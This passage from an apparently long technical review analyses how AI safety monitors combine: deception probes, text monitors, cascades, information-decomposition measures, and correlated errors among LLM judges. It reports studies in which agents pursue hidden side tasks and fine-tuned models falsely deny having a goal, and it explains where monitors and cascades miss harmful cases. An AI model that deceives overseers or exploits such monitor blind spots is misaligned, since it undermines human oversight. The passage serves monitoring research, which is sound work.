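In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a different team (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same middle-layer pattern in five models, using ten grade-school maths questions. Removing synergistic heads again did the most harm. When they measured only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, synergy instead rose gradually towards the later middle layers. They reject any claim that language models and brains are biologically equivalent.

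### Which redundancy rule the study used

The methods section of the Urbina-Rodriguez paper gives Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that the study used the MMI rule. Rosas co-wrote both papers. The Urbina-Rodriguez paper does not name its estimator, but the study most likely used Gaussian estimation with the MMI rule. These are the defaults in the public toolbox it used, according to the toolbox's documentation (Imperial MIND Lab, *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*).

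The choice of rule matters a great deal. Under the MMI rule, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either head's current size and either head's next size, according to *hoi.metrics.RedundancyphiID*, BraiNets' documentation for another toolbox. The same rule also determines the other 15 parts that are subtracted to leave persistent synergy.

In a hypothetical example, two heads never influence each other, all the variables are Gaussian, and each head's size has a correlation of 0.6 with its size at the previous token. Each head's current size therefore provides 0.32 bits of information about its next size. The table applies the formulas that Zhang, Shen and colleagues give for the MMI rule.

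| Pair of heads | Total information about next sizes | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sizes correlated at 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Exact copies | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The method classifies all the information as persistent synergy even for the independent heads. The other 15 parts, some of which are negative, sum to zero. The minimum-synergy decomposition would treat each head's 0.32 bits about the pair's next state as unique to that head, with no synergy. The two rules agree when a Gaussian target is a single number, but here the target is a pair.

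A high rank may therefore mean only that a head's activity is steady over time and independent of the other heads. This would also explain the results of the damage experiments, because a head unlike any other is harder to replace. The finding would still be interesting, since it would mean that middle-layer heads duplicate each other less, but it would not show that they integrate information, which is Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' interpretation.

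A researcher could test this by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt. Any synergy that remained could not come from interaction between the heads. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffled controls for such measurements, but the original study describes none.

Gaussian estimation would also miss an exclusive-or between two heads. Small samples are less of a worry than with full activations, because each calculation involves only four variables, with 99 steps from one token to the next. For unrelated series without memory, the estimate of joint information would be too high by about 0.03 bits, and by more if the sizes changed slowly.

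### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use information decomposition whenever they claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They apply this to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

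One of their tests checks whether two parts have positive synergy about their joint future. With the MMI rule, this synergy is the joint gain, which is also the formula in BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID*. The two independent heads would pass with 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 bits. But the rule gives the highest synergy the equations allow, so a positive result does not show that the true value is positive.

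Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule gives only an upper bound. They advise researchers to try a second definition that could disagree with the first, test their software on examples with known answers, and compare the results with shuffled data. In an experiment they describe, ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The synergy remained when Williams and Beer's definition replaced the MMI rule, but this is a weak check because both definitions find redundancy between two independent coins. The experiment's comparison with shuffled data is better evidence.

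They also warn that the study of attention heads covers only pairs, so it would miss synergy that requires three or more heads. Synergy in a system's behaviour does not prove that its mechanism combines the parts, so they recommend supporting claims about mechanisms with interventions, such as removing components.

Several of their broader ideas are still conjectures. For example, they predict that a reasoning model will have less synergy within each step of computation than an ordinary model, because it writes intermediate results down and reads them back.

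### Why synergy between heads says little about monitors

A monitor has to provide information about a label, but the study of attention heads measured information about the heads' own next sizes, which can be completely different. Suppose one head's size is related to deception and a second head adds no information about deception once the first is known. The joint gain about deception is then zero, however much synergy the pair has about its next state. Conversely, two heads whose sizes vary at random from token to token have no synergy about the future, but the pair would still reveal deception perfectly if their sizes matched only in deceptive responses.

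The size of a head's output is also a poor substitute for a probe's score, because a linear probe learns to use the output's direction. It can give opposite scores to two outputs that have the same size but point in opposite directions.

Finally, developers usually train a probe on a whole layer. A language model adds the outputs of its heads to a running total that later layers use, so a probe on that total may already have access to information that two heads provide only together. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found evidence that a single linear probe can read such information. They gave models sequences that followed a rule, such as "cat dog dog cat", and trained a probe to identify the rule from one layer's contribution to the running total. They then tested it on sequences with entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the heads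 are most synergistic by the study's measure.

Because of synergy between heads, probes on separate parts of a model could miss something that a joint probe would find. Showing that this happens would require training probes to predict a safety label from each part and from both together, then measuring on held-out data how much the joint probe improves on the separate ones.

### Studies with other targets

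Some other decompositions from 2026 are closer to this. Xiu and colleagues decomposed the information that a picture and text provide about a model's answer to a question about the picture, and compared four datasets. On two datasets, synergy between picture and text accounted for a large share of the information. On the other two, one of which was medical, synergy was lower and the text alone contributed more. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and found that synergy developed mainly when the model learned to follow instructions about images, rather than in the earlier stage that aligned its picture and text representations. These results describe how a model reaches its answers and don't measure whether the answers are right.

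*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) studies written reasoning instead of activations. It treats the current step and all the steps before it as the sources, and the final answer as the target. If one step computes 3*x*, the next computes 2*y* and the answer is 3*x* + 2*y*, the information in the two steps is mostly synergistic. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps exceeds both its unique information and its synergy by an adjustable margin.

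The researchers had a language model write up to 50 versions of each problem, with different numbers, to get enough data. They converted the text of each version into vectors, sorted these into ten clusters for each variable and applied the minimum-synergy definition. The method identified redundant steps in a labelled dataset with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for text similarity and 48.4% for information gain.

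The estimates in bits are less reliable, because fifty versions are very few for 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations of clusters. In one example, the estimated synergy rose from 0.12 to 0.34 bits when the number of clusters doubled, although the current step's unique information remained the largest part. Halder and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the number of repetitive steps and the length of the reasoning. Part of this correlation arises because longer reasoning usually has more steps to count.

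The study closest to monitoring, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), uses a true label and trained probes. It examines methods that are supposed to make a model forget part of its training data. The label records whether a text belongs to that part, and the sources are the model's activations before and after unlearning. To estimate redundancy, Goel and colleagues train one logistic-regression probe on each set of activations and penalise the probes for disagreeing. Whatever the two probes can predict while agreeing counts as knowledge that survived unlearning. They describe the estimate as a lower bound because it misses information that such probes cannot extract.

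In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, 0.41 bits of information remained after the simplest unlearning method and 0.08 bits after the most effective one, compared with 0.002 bits in a model retrained without the data. The remaining information also predicted how well later attacks would recover the unlearned material, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. The correlations for a standard test for memorised data were lower, at 0.24 to 0.51.

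Goel and colleagues report no synergy, and their sources are two versions of one model, not two monitors of the same version. Their figures are also inconsistent. The redundant information plus the original model's unique information should equal all the information that the original model's activations contain about the label. That total cannot depend on the unlearning method, because the original model doesn't change. But for the Llama model, the reported parts add up to 0.63 bits with one method and 0.89 with another, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

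## Experiments that combine probes and monitors

Researchers who combine detectors usually report either an AUROC or the share of harmful cases missed at a fixed false-alarm rate. They seldom report how much information the detectors provide together, so the cause of an improvement is often unclear. One detector may provide information that the other doesn't, the label may depend on a pattern across both, or combining them may only reduce noise. The minimum-synergy decomposition counts both patterns and noise reduction as synergy. The difference matters to a developer because retraining the same probe on new examples can reduce some kinds of noise, but detecting a pattern across two detectors requires both of them.

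### Probes on several layers of one model

Once a model has computed its activations, running probes on extra layers takes almost no additional compute. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested ensembles of probes from several layers on 12 models. Compared with single-layer probes, the ensembles raised AUROC by 29% on one deception test and by 78% on another.

These gains partly reflect weak baselines. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe that improved by 78% must have started at 0.56 or lower, which is barely better than guessing. On the other test, the baseline was at most 0.78. The 78% gain therefore shows that using several layers can greatly improve a probe that barely works, but not how much it would improve a good one.

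Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction separating deceptive from honest responses rotates across layers, which would explain why a probe trained at one layer can fail at another. But a probe retrained at each layer follows the rotation, so the rotation alone does not mean that the layers contain different information. The rotation might still help an ensemble, because probes that use different directions can pick up different noise. The earlier control with retrained copies would test whether the ensemble benefits from different information or only from noise reduction. If several copies of the best single-layer probe matched the ensemble, the extra layers would have contributed only noise reduction.

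*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting conversations in which Claude helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system uses a single linear probe, trained on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 joined into one vector. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, this probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful test cases. Probes on fewer layers consistently missed more.

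A linear probe on joined layers can subtract one layer's activation from another's, which an average of separate probes normally can't do. A later activation equals an earlier one plus whatever the layers in between added, so giving the two equal and opposite weights cancels their common part and leaves only the addition. The same kind of noise cancellation gave one score a negative weight in the Gaussian example. Training probes separately doesn't favor such weights, because each probe is trained to predict the label on its own. The joint probe is still linear, so it could not detect an exclusive-or between two layers. Its advantage over smaller sets of layers could come from noise reduction, cancellation or a layer with unique information, and miss rates alone don't show which.

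#### Averaging six layers or reading them jointly

*Telling FIBS* compares these approaches more directly. Its simplest detector averages the scores of six linear probes, one per layer. A second averages the scores of six small neural networks. The other two detectors process all six layers together. The axial probe is a small transformer that exchanges information between tokens and between layers. The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe joins the layers at each token, compresses the result and measures how the compressed features vary together across tokens.

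The main test used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user did not ask for. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then subtracted one score from the other. This removes whatever the transcript adds to both scores, so it is another case of noise cancellation, this time with a single probe used twice.

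On most of the larger models, the four detectors' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, on which the joint detectors did far better. On Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, that ranking reversed at a strict threshold.

| Detector | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Caught at 1% false alarms, Kimi K3 | Caught at 1% false alarms, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
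| Average of six linear probes | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Average of six small neural networks | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Axial probe | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| EFC probe | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |

The gap between the joint detectors and the averaged probes in the Kimi K3 column might come from synergy between layers. The EFC probe could in principle use a pattern like the earlier one, in which two scores were positively correlated among deceptive responses and negatively correlated among honest ones. But the gap might also exist because the joint detectors used every token of the final question and answer, while the averaged probes used only the last token, or because the joint detectors are more flexible. The axial probe for Kimi K3 has 8.1 million parameters, compared with 43,000 for all six linear probes combined.

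A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture on all four combinations of one or six layers and one or all tokens. If the gain appeared only with six layers, regardless of the number of tokens, the layers would be responsible. Calculating the joint gain requires a single-layer baseline in any case, and none of the four detectors in the main comparison uses just one layer.

A probe can gain from more inputs without reading more layers, because even one layer can contain many weak signals. Kumar (2026) found no statistically significant linear subspace for deception, but probes that used at least five dimensions recovered the signal from features that were each too weak to pass the test. This resembles noise reduction more than exclusive-or, because many slightly informative measurements can add up to a good one.

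### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then combined their all-layer probe with a text classifier. They had fine-tuned two language models as classifiers, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. Each read the user's messages and Claude's replies. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain harmful information. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data.

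On its own, the probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. A weighted average of the probe's and small classifier's scores missed substantially fewer harmful cases than either alone. Adding the extra-small classifier to the small one improved results only modestly, although that pair takes much more compute to run than the probe and small classifier.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair by minimising misses on the test set, which favours the ensembles over the single detectors. The bias is probably small, because each pair had only one weight to tune and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and small classifier. Both pairs had the same advantage, so it can't easily explain why one improved more than the other.

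#### What the rank correlation shows

To explain the result, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the test exchanges. The rank correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers, so they concluded that the probe's mistakes were more independent.

The researchers calculated the correlation across all the exchanges instead of separately for harmful and harmless ones, so it does not measure mistakes directly. Two good detectors agree largely because both are right. In the Gaussian model, if half of all cases are harmful, two detectors with separations of 2 and independent errors still have an overall correlation of 0.5, which rises to 0.69 with separations of 3.

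This objection may strengthen the conclusion. The probe is more accurate than the extra-small classifier, so if errors play no part, it should agree with the small classifier more than the extra-small classifier does. But the measured correlation was lower. The probe therefore probably shares fewer errors with the small classifier, unless the detectors' accuracy at the strict threshold is a poor guide to their accuracy elsewhere.

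The probe was also a better partner because it was more accurate. Some invented figures show how the benefits of higher accuracy and lower error correlation might compare. If the small classifier has a separation of 2, a partner with a separation of 1.8 and an error correlation of 0.7 would raise the best combined separation to 2.08. Increasing the partner's separation to 1.95 would raise the combined separation to 2.14, and then reducing the error correlation to 0.4 would raise it to 2.36. Lower error correlation could therefore account for most of the benefit, but the actual split depends on correlations within each class.

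It is less certain that the probe's errors differ *because* it uses activations. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the small text classifier was based on Haiku 4.5. The probe was also trained on about a quarter of the data, with graded labels from a classifier based on Sonnet 4. The graded labels probably matter little, since the researchers got similar performance with ordinary ones. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might have made errors that differed just as much. Testing a probe on Haiku's activations and a text classifier based on Sonnet would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of using its activations.

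The experiment is good evidence of a joint gain, but it doesn't show which type. Equal weights worked well, as the Gaussian model predicts for two similarly accurate detectors with partly independent errors. This model can explain the gain without unique information or a complicated pattern.

#### The deployed version

In the version Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the small classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system needed about an eighth of the compute of an earlier cascade of two text classifiers.

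Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts. These counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer, because a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about half the time if both systems had the same underlying rate of weaknesses. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude. The new system flagged 0.050% of real traffic, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade, and in separate tests the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The new system's clearest benefit is its lower cost.

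### Other attempts to add internal information

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared a monitor that was given only the text with one that was also given a deception probe's scores for individual tokens. The scores gave only a weak boost in performance.

If adding the probe's scores to the monitor's prompt gives only a small boost, the scores may contain little that the monitor could not already get from the text, or the monitor may make poor use of a list of numbers. The second case is a form of combination loss. A small trained combiner that receives the monitor's final score and the probe's score would distinguish the two cases. If it gained much more than the prompted monitor, the probe's scores contained useful information that the monitor did not use.

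In another attempt, methods that use a model's internals failed to improve an AI agent that was auditing models for hidden behaviours. The result comes from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark cited in *Telling FIBS*. The agent had to choose which tools to use and interpret their output, so this result too may reflect how the agent used the information. It is still a reason not to assume that access to activations will always help.

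Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result for StateWitness, a detector that can also answer questions about its verdict and point to the tokens behind it. Its mean AUROC across seven deception datasets was 0.916. The percentages they report imply about 0.82 for the best text monitor and 0.73 for the best probe. Adding StateWitness to existing monitors reduced the number of deceptive examples they missed. If a response is flagged whenever any monitor flags it, adding another monitor can never increase the number of misses, even if the new one flags at random, so the reduction is evidence that StateWitness adds useful information only if the total number of false alarms stays fixed.

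Among text monitors alone, *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found that three diverse monitors gained 2.4 times as much as three identical ones.

#### A case in which the text cannot reveal the answer

The clearest experimental evidence of unique information comes from models trained to hide a goal. *Telling FIBS* compares two such models that both denied having a particular goal when asked, one falsely and one truthfully. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text gave no way to tell the lie from the honest denial. The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

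If half of the denials are lies, the probe's verdicts at those rates provide 0.74 bits of information about whether a denial is a lie. A text monitor that reads only the transcript provides none, so the probe's information is unique to it. This is consistent with the proof that a prompt and its activations determine each other, because that proof applies to one fixed model. Here the label depends on which model produced the text, which activations can reveal even when the text does not.

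Some of the separation might come from other differences between the two fine-tuned models. The team also tested each model separately, comparing its denials of a goal it had with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers present evidence that the last model may not have believed it had the goal in that setting, in which case its denial was not a lie by their definition.

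The monitored model could also report on itself. Its probabilities for admitting or denying a falsehood gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. So although the information is missing from the transcript, a developer who can question the model again may not need a probe to get it. Combining the probe with this self-report would show whether each provides information the other lacks.

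### Cascades from probes to text monitors

Running a text monitor on every conversation is expensive, so several teams use a probe to choose which conversations the text monitor reads. These cascades differ in which conversations they pass on and how they use the text monitor's answer.

| Cascade | Cases passed to the text monitor | Final decision on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Those with probe scores closest to the median | Average of the two scores |
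| Kramár and colleagues | Those between two thresholds | The text monitor's verdict |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Those above one threshold | Weighted average of the two scores |

McKenzie and colleagues varied the share of conversations that the probe passed to the text monitor. For a given amount of compute, this cascade did better than either method alone, even when the text monitor was a very small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3-1B, that was less accurate than the probe. They also tried passing on the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores, and tried keeping the higher of the two scores or replacing the probe's score with the monitor's. Passing on conversations with probe scores near the median and averaging the two scores gave the most consistent results.

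They concluded that the probe and the text monitor make different types of errors. Averaging gives the text monitor a positive weight, so in the Gaussian model it can help only if the error correlation is below *d*₂/*d*₁. The improvement with a weak text monitor is therefore evidence that its errors are not too strongly correlated with the probe's, but not that it has unique information.

Their rule for choosing cases depends on the share of high-stakes conversations in the data. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the probe was least certain. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median score would belong to a harmless conversation, and the cascade would send many easy cases to the text monitor. A developer would have to move the range towards the highest scores.

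Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their thresholds on validation data. They tested on harmless prompts and prompts that asked Gemini for help with cyberattacks, using an error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor had an error of 2.04%, and the main probe had 2.64%. A cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Flash and kept the probe's verdict on the rest had a lower error than either. The team also estimated that such a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

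The error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the cascade's settings, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, though the reduction in cost is not. Past a certain point, passing more cases to the text monitor increased the error. If that pattern is real, Flash is worse than the probe on cases where the probe is confident, even though Flash is better overall.

#### Why a cascade can gain without unique information

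Independent noise is enough to produce the same pattern. In an example where half of the responses are deceptive, the earlier probe and text monitor have separations of 2 and 1.5 and independent errors. The text monitor has no unique information here. With each threshold midway between the two means, the probe is right 84.1% of the time and the text monitor 77.3%.

If the text monitor's verdict replaces the probe's whenever the probe's chance of being right is below 77.3%, the text monitor decides 30% of responses and this cascade is right 88.0% of the time. The best weighted sum of both scores would be right 89.4% of the time, but it requires running the text monitor on every response. The cascade therefore gets most of the benefit of combining the two with far fewer text monitor runs. Passing more cases to the text monitor lowers the accuracy, which falls to 77.3% if it decides every case.

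A gain from a cascade is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Replacing the text monitor with a retrained copy of the probe would again be a useful control. Kramár and colleagues already have similar copies, because they trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their main probe is nonlinear, so different starting points can produce different errors. If a cascade from one of these probes to an average of the others did as well as the cascade with Flash, the text would not be needed to explain the improvement.

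A cascade with one threshold can also miss harmful exchanges that its second stage would catch, and the average error can hide this. In Anthropic's system, a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the text classifier, even if the harm would be obvious from the text. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by setting a low threshold, so the probe passes on about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally flags. On their test set, the cascade still missed fewer harmful cases than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

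### What published error rates can tell

As of December 2026, no published study appears to decompose the scores of several monitors against a safety label. Halder and colleagues, Riedl and Rosas, and Goel and colleagues have done similar work, but with different sources or a different target.

*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) links a synergy score to one kind of failure, hallucination, in models that process both images and text. The score's two sources are the image and the text, not two monitors. The method does not estimate redundancy separately and counts it in both the visual part and the language part, so the score is synergy minus redundancy, the same mixture as interaction information.

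Published error rates are enough for a partial answer, however. For yes/no verdicts, they determine every part of the minimum-synergy decomposition except the synergy.

In Kramár and colleagues' results for multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, Flash missed fewer of the harmful conversations than the main probe did (13.5% versus 26.3%), but it falsely flagged more of the harmless ones (19.7% versus 11.5%).

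One monitor's unique information is the least that the two verdicts could jointly provide, given these rates, minus what the other monitor provides alone. The joint information is smallest if the probe flags only conversations that Flash also flags. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the pair would then provide 0.377 bits.

| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Flash alone | 0.354 |
| Probe alone | 0.312 |
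| Redundant | 0.289 |
| Unique to Flash | 0.065 |
| Unique to the probe | 0.023 |

Most of the information in either verdict is redundant, but each monitor also provides some unique information. The result for the probe is fragile because it depends on few harmless conversations. The percentages imply there were only 61, of which Flash falsely flagged 12 and the probe 7. If the probe had also flagged 12, it would have had no unique information. The calculation also uses the probe's verdicts at only one threshold. The probe's full scores contain more information, and at a lower threshold it might match Flash's detection rate.

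The published rates are consistent with synergy anywhere from zero to a sizeable part of the total. Synergy would be zero if the probe flagged only conversations that Flash also flagged. If the two made independent errors within each class, they would jointly provide 0.53 bits, of which 0.16 would be synergy.

*Telling FIBS* also compares the EFC probe with a text monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 on BashArena, a test in which agents with broad access to a computer system may pursue hidden side tasks. Both scored the same 50,976 steps by one agent. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.976, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 73% of the steps that counted as misbehaviour and the text monitor caught 35%.

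At that threshold, adding noise to the probe's verdicts could reproduce the text monitor's error rates. The text monitor's verdicts therefore have no unique information relative to the probe's, and anything they add must be synergy. The pair could still catch nearly everything if the text monitor mainly catches steps that the probe misses, but the combined catch rate stays at 73% if it catches only steps that the probe also catches.

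The researchers would need only eight counts to find out: the number of steps flagged by both monitors, the probe alone, the text monitor alone and neither, with separate counts for misbehaviour and harmless steps. With the paired scores, they could also run the held-out test of joint gain, including its control with a retrained probe.

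## Shared errors and the effective number of monitors

Paired verdicts also give the error correlation between two monitors. This is the ordinary correlation between two lists, one for each monitor, that have a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both monitors fail on exactly the same cases.

For larger groups, researchers often convert the average correlation into a number of monitors. Suppose *k* monitors produce equally noisy scores, and the noise in any two has correlation *r*. If σ² is the variance of the noise in one score, the variance of the noise in their average is

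σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With independent noise, this is simply σ²/*k*. The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As *k* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. If the correlation is 0.25, even a thousand monitors are worth fewer than four independent ones.

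### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine language models from seven families. The models acted as judges, evaluating text much as a text monitor does. They classified 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main one, MNLI, they had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and the most common label counted as correct.

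The nine judges' errors on MNLI had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%) and all nine were right on 290. If they had erred independently at the same rates, the expected counts would have been 0.04 items with all nine wrong and about 29 with all nine right.

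The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation of independent votes. SNLI is the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI involves choosing the more plausible of two hypotheses. As a further check, Kohli added RewardBench, which involves choosing the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel | Best judge | Independent votes |
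|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than independent votes would give. Other ways of combining the votes helped little. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy to only 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability without the correct answers closed 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but made the MNLI panel worse. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

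Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a demanding test, because identifying that judge requires the correct answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

### Twenty-one judges that beat the best one

Combining judges worked better in a labelling study at Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges whether product descriptions supported claims such as that a laptop stand is silver. The judges were seven models from different companies, each with three prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

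The results are compatible because an effective number of 2.6 is well above one, and because the effective number doesn't determine how much a majority vote improves on its members. In both studies, the best judge was about four points more accurate than the average judge. The majority vote's error rate was only about a seventh lower than the average judge's on MNLI, but more than half lower on the product data.

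A majority vote fails when more than half of the monitors are wrong on the same case. How often this happens depends on how the errors are spread across cases, and panels with the same average correlation can differ in that spread. Consider two invented panels of nine monitors. In the first, all nine are right on the same half of the cases, and on the other half each is independently wrong 40% of the time. In the second, all nine are wrong together on one case in 17, and on the rest each is independently wrong 15% of the time.

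| | Many contested cases | A few impossible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each monitor | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| All nine wrong | 0.01% | 5.9% |

Both panels have the same effective number, but the one with the better majority vote is about 450 times as likely to fail completely.

The judges disagreed on 68% of the items in Kohli's main dataset, MNLI, and the majority was right on only 63% of those. On the product data, more than 85% of the judges agreed on 78% of the products, so a typical judge's mistakes were easier to outvote.

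The Amazon study's labels also favour the panel. The researchers accepted an automatically generated label for 88.9% of the products because the panel agreed with it. The panel could not be marked wrong on these products, but a judge that disagreed with it could. Scarinci and colleagues' audit of 400 such cases suggests that about 2% of all products had a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Correcting for this lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 94%, depending on how often it endorsed the same wrong labels. To match the panel, it would have to be right on about seven in ten of these mislabelled products, even though most of the other judges were wrong on them. The panel was probably still more accurate than the best judge, but by less than three points.

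### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s. Some proposed running several independently written versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

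The programs were very reliable. In a million tests, six of them never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programmers at both universities made the same kinds of mistake.

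In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that even apparently unrelated faults sometimes caused failures on the same input, because they affected the calculations for the same unusual cases. They also stress that they concluded only that calculations assuming independence could greatly overstate the reliability of voting, not that voting was useless.

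Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that a vote among three of the programs failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often, so shared failures removed most of the theoretical gain but left a large one. As with Kohli's judges, the panel beat a typical member but not necessarily the best, since no vote could improve on the six programs that never failed.

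### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious cause of shared errors is using the same model repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Predictions of such juries' accuracy were within two percentage points of the actual figure when they included the correlation, but were typically off by eight or nine points when they assumed independence.

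#### Model families

Mixing models from different companies reduces the correlation, but not by much. In the Amazon study, the correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models from different companies. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

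Family seems to matter more in the study closest to monitoring, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). In it, 16 models rated the severity of failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions, in 2,904 coding sessions. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Averaging different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, and the best combinations always included models from different companies. However, the scores treated as correct came from a group of language models. Any error those models shared with the monitors would not have been counted, so the true correlations could be higher.

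*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures. Two yes/no monitors that are both wrong on a case always give the same answer, so the relevant measure for them is how often they are wrong on the same case.

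#### Similar models as overseers

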